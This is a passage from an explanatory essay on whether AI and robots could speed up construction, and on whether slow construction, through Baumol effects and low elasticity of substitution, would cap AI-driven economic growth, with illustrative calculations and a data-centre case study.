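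Materials make up the other half of construction cost, or 30% of the home's price, so making them 20% cheaper would take another 6% off the price. Robots in mines, mills and trucks might achieve some of that, although common building materials are already very cheap for their weight. Cheap site labour could also make some expensive materials unnecessary. For example, builders would have less reason to look for a substitute for drywall if a robot could install it for a few dollars an hour.

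### The case for building a house in a day

Vernon (2023), in *Rapid Construction Techniques*, is much more optimistic, arguing that robots can save time as well as wages. The paper begins with a competition in the early 1980s in which workers built an ordinary timber-framed house entirely on site in under three hours. This took months of planning, and many workers stood idle until their few minutes of work came. Builders normally work more slowly because so much planning and idle labour is too expensive.

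A house under construction is empty much of the time because workers go home at night and one trade waits for another to finish or for an inspector to come. Vernon imagines humanoid robots that can switch from carpentry to plumbing by changing programs and work nearly around the clock. Tesla's target price for its humanoid is $20,000, so a robot might cost a few dollars an hour over its working life.

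Vernon estimates that a house takes 1,500 to 5,000 hours of labour and that a hundred robots could build most houses in a day. The one-day estimate is optimistic even on Vernon's own figures, because a hundred robots working 24 hours at human speed would supply 2,400 hours, enough only for houses in the lower part of the range. Elsewhere Vernon supposes that a robot is half as capable as a person and works 16 hours a day. A hundred of those robots would do the equivalent of 800 human hours a day and take about two to six days per house. Even a week would be far shorter than the six to twelve months that construction takes now.

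Building this fast would cut costs that the 30% calculation leaves out, such as loan interest. A builder who finishes in a week hardly needs a construction loan. The savings could be larger on big projects, since interest can make up half the upfront cost of a nuclear plant that takes more than ten years to build. Robots could also work in sequence, each cutting its piece to fit what the last one built, so they would need less planning than the crew that built the three-hour house.

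Vernon acknowledges that the robots might turn out like early self-driving software, which was impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in everyday use. Errors may be less serious in construction, because a badly cut board does less harm than a road accident and people can work beside the robots to correct them. But the plan depends on versatile, dexterous robots that companies have not yet managed to build.

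### Which causes of stagnation could AI remove?

AI could probably help most with design. Builders work from sparse drawings because detailed ones cost too much for a single house. Suppose a complete digital model would prevent $5,000 of mistakes on site, but engineers charge $20,000 to make it, so the builder doesn't buy one. If AI could make the model for $500, it would be worth buying even for a small house. Subcontractors would also have less to guess, so new methods would be less risky to try.

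Everett (1993), in *Design-Fabrication Interface*, blames the failure of construction robotics partly on the separation between designers and builders. AI could help them share information, and contractors have started to use it for related work. According to WSJ's *Construction Companies See Promise in AI Agents*, startups offer AI tools for scheduling and design, and superintendents at one Minneapolis contractor dictate their daily site logs to an AI tool while driving.

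Cheap design could also weaken the link D'Amico and colleagues draw between small firms and slow improvement, because a small firm could rent a good AI system by the job instead of paying for its own. AI might therefore reduce some of the harm regulation does by keeping firms small, even if the regulation stayed the same.

Differences between sites should matter less too. Bedrock's excavators already adjust to ground that changes as they dig. Robots could also keep what they learn on one project and share it with every other machine running the same software, so builders would lose less knowledge between jobs.

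Transport and materials would be harder to improve. Self-driving trucks could make deliveries cheaper, but the parts of a factory-built house would still be as bulky. Robots working on site could avoid that problem by using ordinary lumber and concrete, but builders would still have to buy them.

Permits would become a larger share of the delay as building got faster. If construction takes a year after a two-year wait for approval, cutting it to a week shortens the whole project by only about a third. AI could prepare applications and check them against the rules, but it couldn't make a council approve a building that the neighbours oppose. Vernon expects builders with idle robots to press cities for faster decisions, and suggests that inspectors could watch the robots' video instead of visiting each site. This might work in places that want to grow, but in cities where residents don't want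 more housing, builders would more likely send their robots elsewhere.

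## Would slow construction hold back growth driven by AI?

Some economists expect slow industries to keep AI from speeding up the whole economy very much. Applied to construction, their argument goes like this:

1. AI will not make building much faster or cheaper for a long time.
2. The rest of the economy needs buildings and can't easily replace them with anything else.
3. An essential industry that grows slowly and is hard to replace is a bottleneck, so it limits how fast the whole economy can grow.
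4. Therefore even very capable AI will not bring explosive growth, which economists often put at 30% a year or more, until building speeds up.

The productivity record is evidence that construction productivity is hard to raise. It doesn't show how much slow construction would hurt the rest of the economy, or whether builders could meet higher demand by hiring more people.

### Who makes the argument

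*Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), by the economist Eli Dourado, makes the version of the argument closest to construction. It looks at housing, energy, transport and health care, and argues that computers did little for them because their main problems were land-use rules, lawsuits, public opposition and expensive clinical trials. Dourado expects AI to face the same problems. The essay mentions construction only briefly, doubting that robots will help because they need so much capital. Its main point about housing is political, so it would mostly hold even if robots could build houses for free. Poleg argues in *The Office Theory of Everything* that housing's failure to innovate also holds back productivity in the rest of the economy. Expensive housing could do this by keeping workers out of the cities where they would be most productive.

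*The Great Inflection* (2023) is a debate between Matt Clancy, an economist, and Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher, about what would happen if AI could do most or all human work. Clancy gave a 10 to 20% chance that growth would reach ten times its past rate for at least a decade, and Besiroglu gave 65%. Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks", including planning permission, scarce materials and work that needs a body, and thinks they would add up. Although Besiroglu is more optimistic, he is the one who names construction, and he expects its prices to rise relative to others once AI does most knowledge work.

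In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) base their argument on bottlenecks in general, which they call weak links. They study farming, carmaking, computers, retail and software, but not construction. One of their examples of work that people may keep doing for decades, though, is rewiring a renovated building.

### Why slow industries become expensive

Suppose a factory worker and a builder both earn $20 an hour. Better machines triple the factory worker's hourly output, and factories competing for workers raise the wage to $60. Construction firms then have to pay about $60 too, or their workers will leave. A television that used to take an hour to make now takes 20 minutes, so its labour still costs $20. A house still takes 3,000 hours to build, so its labour cost rises from $60,000 to about $180,000.

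This is called the Baumol effect. American construction since 1970 fits it fairly well, because builders' pay kept up with pay elsewhere while their measured productivity fell.

How much slow construction would hold back growth depends on how easily buyers can switch to other things, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose buildings become twice as expensive relative to other goods. If the elasticity is 1, people halve the amount of building they buy relative to everything else, so construction's share of spending stays the same. If it is 0.5, they cut that amount by only about 29%, and construction's share rises. With an elasticity below 1, the slow industry therefore takes up a growing share of the economy and pulls the overall growth rate towards its own.

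Computers show the same effect in a technology that has improved quickly. Jones and Tonetti note that a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%.

The assumed elasticity of 0.3 between tasks is based on studies of how easily firms can swap capital for labour, most of which find values between 0.3 and 0.7. Those studies don't measure how easily people can replace buildings with other goods, so the right number for construction is uncertain.

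### How low is the ceiling?

As an illustration, suppose construction makes up 4.5% of output and never grows at all, while everything else grows x-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, total output compared with today is

1 / (0.955/x + 0.045)

As x grows, 0.955/x shrinks towards zero, so total output can never exceed 1/0.045, about 22 times today's level. The table uses the same assumptions with two other elasticities.

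| Growth in everything else | Total output if elasticity is 0.3 | If it is 0.5 | If it is 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10-fold | 3.6-fold | 7.1-fold | 9.0-fold |
| 100-fold | 3.8-fold | 18-fold | 81-fold |
| Unlimited | 3.8-fold | 22-fold | No ceiling |

A 22-fold ceiling leaves room for a lot of growth. If everything other than construction grew by 30% a year, total output would grow by 28% in the first year, 16% in the eleventh and about 2% in the twenty-first. The economy would be almost nine times as large after ten years. But at an elasticity of 0.3, growth would already be below 1% in the eleventh year. So even if construction never grew, total output might still grow explosively before construction held it back. How soon that happened would depend heavily on the elasticity, which nobody knows well.

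Jones and Tonetti reach a much lower limit when they leave more of the economy unchanged. They suppose that machines become infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth, because the other two thirds of the economy still limits it. On this calculation, construction would be only a small part of what holds output back.

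### Why construction might matter sooner

Construction may slow growth sooner than its share of output suggests, because a company that wants to make more robots, medicines or electricity usually has to build a plant first. Suppose a robot factory takes two years to build and another year to earn the cost of a second. If the owner waits for that money before building the next one, the number of factories doubles every three years, or grows by about 26% a year. If construction took six months, the number would double every eighteen months, or grow by about 59% a year.

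Owners could expand faster by borrowing, or by pooling the earnings of several factories to start new ones early. They could also run existing plants for more hours a day and put machines into offices that AI had emptied. Slow construction would still delay each new plant, but companies can build many plants at once, so this doesn't by itself limit how many they finish each year.

### Could the industry just build more?

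The calculation above assumes that construction never grows, which is a much stronger assumption than flat productivity. With flat productivity, the number of buildings constructed can still double if people work twice as many hours.

In the debate, Besiroglu proposed a useful test for claims that some resource will limit growth. The resource must be vital, extremely hard to replace even with advanced technology, and so scarce that a huge effort couldn't increase its supply about tenfold. Buildings are vital and often hard to replace, but a huge effort might produce many more of them.

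In the illustration with an elasticity of 0.5, buildings cost 100 times as much relative to other goods by the time everything else has grown tenfold, and they take up about a third of all spending. At those prices, people would move into construction even if they were slow at it. If the industry employs 5% of workers and AI frees another 15% from other jobs to join them, construction output could quadruple without any gain in productivity, which would raise the ceiling from about 22-fold to 89-fold. Robots could raise it further, since factories can keep making more of them. They wouldn't have to be better or cheaper than human builders, as long as there were enough of them and they could do the work.

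New workers need training, though, and an accountant can't become an electrician in a month. The industry would also need more materials, equipment and permits. Conversable Economist (2026), discussing Jones's work, points out that AI can't create more land or natural resources either. Clancy objects that people who lost work on docks and assembly lines also moved to jobs that machines couldn't do, and American growth stayed at around 2% a year. This history is a reason to doubt that growth would suddenly accelerate, but past automation was slow, and nobody has seen machines take over a large part of office work within a decade.

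Poorer countries have expanded their physical capital very quickly. The forum post *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, by an engineer who works on AI systems, reports that South Korea's capital stock grew by about 13.2% a year at the peak of its boom. China's electricity production grew by about 14.2% a year from 2004 to 2007. Growth at South Korea's peak rate would double the capital stock in less than six years, so slow building in the United States today is a poor guide to how fast a country can build.

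Both countries were adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, which is easier than growing at the technological frontier. Their record also falls well short of explosive growth. A capital stock that grows by 13.2% a year becomes 3.5 times as large in a decade, compared with almost 14 times at 30% a year. Output could grow faster than the capital stock if each machine also became more productive, and the engineer expects future technology to make capital goods much cheaper to produce. The post argues that energy need not be the limit, since a solar panel generates as much energy in about a year as was used to make it.

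### Growth that needs fewer buildings

The same post argues that an economy could grow very fast without construction growing at the same rate. People who become ten times richer probably won't want ten houses each. They may spend more on things like medical equipment and computer chips, which are worth a lot for their weight. An MRI machine can cost over $1 million, largely because designing and making complex equipment in small numbers takes so much skilled labour. If AI could do the skilled work, hospitals might get many more machines without a matching increase in concrete and steel.

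According to a comment in the LessWrong discussion *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, the semiconductor industry could become the main driver of faster growth by around 2040 if it grew by 30% a year, even if the industries on Dourado's list stayed stagnant. At 100% a year, this would happen around 2030.

This reply amounts to assuming a higher elasticity than Jones and Tonetti do. If people could easily switch from buildings to other goods, the ceiling would rise, and at an elasticity of 1 it would disappear. The falling share of income going to computers is evidence against a higher elasticity, as is Clancy's remark that industries with explosive progress tend to become cheap and shrink as a share of GDP. Chips also need factories and electricity, so even this kind of growth requires some building.

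### Can research remove the bottleneck?

High prices should also attract research. Besiroglu expects investors to target whatever holds growth back, including physical work. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises Jones and Tonetti's model for leaving this out. Its new ideas come from a single pool that improves work across the whole economy, so researchers can't concentrate on the tasks where progress is slowest. Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, since their numbers could grow with investment instead of with the human population.

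Clancy replies that companies have always had this incentive. Research spending has grown enormously over the past century without speeding up growth. Construction fits Besiroglu's argument particularly poorly, because its relative prices have risen for fifty years and builders still spend very little on research. But most builders are too small to profit from research, whereas a robotics company can sell the same machine to thousands of them. AI may also make research much cheaper, which higher construction prices alone couldn't do.

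In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation speeds up research, which produces more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in their main scenario reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and incomes become infinite before 2060, unless people always have to do some essential tasks. Jones (2026) likewise argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

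In the scenario that continues the historical pattern, growth is practically the same for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or never manage the last 3%. If this is right, growth this century depends on how quickly machines take over the other 97% of tasks, and hardly at all on whether a robot can ever do the hardest job on a building site.

That speed is hard to measure. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines had taken them over. From this, they estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people in the private business sector. If automation happened at half the speed ChatGPT reported, the estimate drops to 0.1 points. The future may also differ from the past. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come much sooner than Jones does, so *Weak links and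 limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

### Will governments change the rules?

If AI could make a country several times richer, its government would have a strong reason to remove rules that stood in the way. Besiroglu thinks this incentive may be stronger than any that earlier technologies created. Clancy expects governments to update their rules eventually, but slowly, through democratic politics, and considers predictions about how AI will change politics speculative.

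The people who block a project often have little to gain from national growth. A homeowner who dislikes a nearby apartment building will still dislike it if GDP is rising by 10% a year. High house prices have already given cities a reason to approve more homes, yet permitting has become steadily slower. Factory owners can look for a state or country that will approve the project, but it's harder to build homes elsewhere because people want to live near their jobs and families.

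Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than the technology will. They still expect AI to improve quickly and transform society. Since clinical trials will delay new medicines, they want to ask how trials could become faster without becoming less safe. Officials could ask the same about building permits, for example by working out which checks a computer could do in minutes and which need a public decision.

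### The data-centre boom as a test

AI companies badly want data centres and have a great deal of money to spend on them. In November 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) puts the spending behind this growth at $4 trillion. The plans include 93 large AI sites with a combined capacity of around 50 gigawatts, or more than half a gigawatt each on average.

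Doubling in five years means growth of about 15% a year, slightly faster than China's electricity production grew during its boom, though data centres are a far smaller system than China's grid. The amount of computing they do can grow even faster, because newer chips do more with the same electricity.

The IEA also warns that the boom could overwhelm power grids. The data centres planned in some of the main growth markets would, if all were built, need more power than those markets' peak demand today, according to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026). Morales describes the grid, rather than the supply of AI chips, as the real bottleneck.

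This bottleneck is mostly outside the data-centre site. Companies have put up data-centre buildings quickly despite flat construction productivity, which is evidence against the idea that productivity fixes how much the industry can build. But utilities have to build power lines and substations before they can connect a data centre, and manufacturers may need new factories to make more transformers. Slow construction or permitting of these projects could therefore still delay data centres.

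Shortages are normal when demand rises faster than suppliers expected, and so far they have not stopped the data centre boom. Electricity use by data centres surged in 2025 even as bottlenecks tightened, according to IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026). Data centres are also among the easiest large buildings to expand quickly, because a few rich companies can repeat similar designs on open land. Adding 100,000 homes to a city is harder because it involves many small plots, thousands of neighbours and buyers who can't pay whatever it costs to finish sooner.
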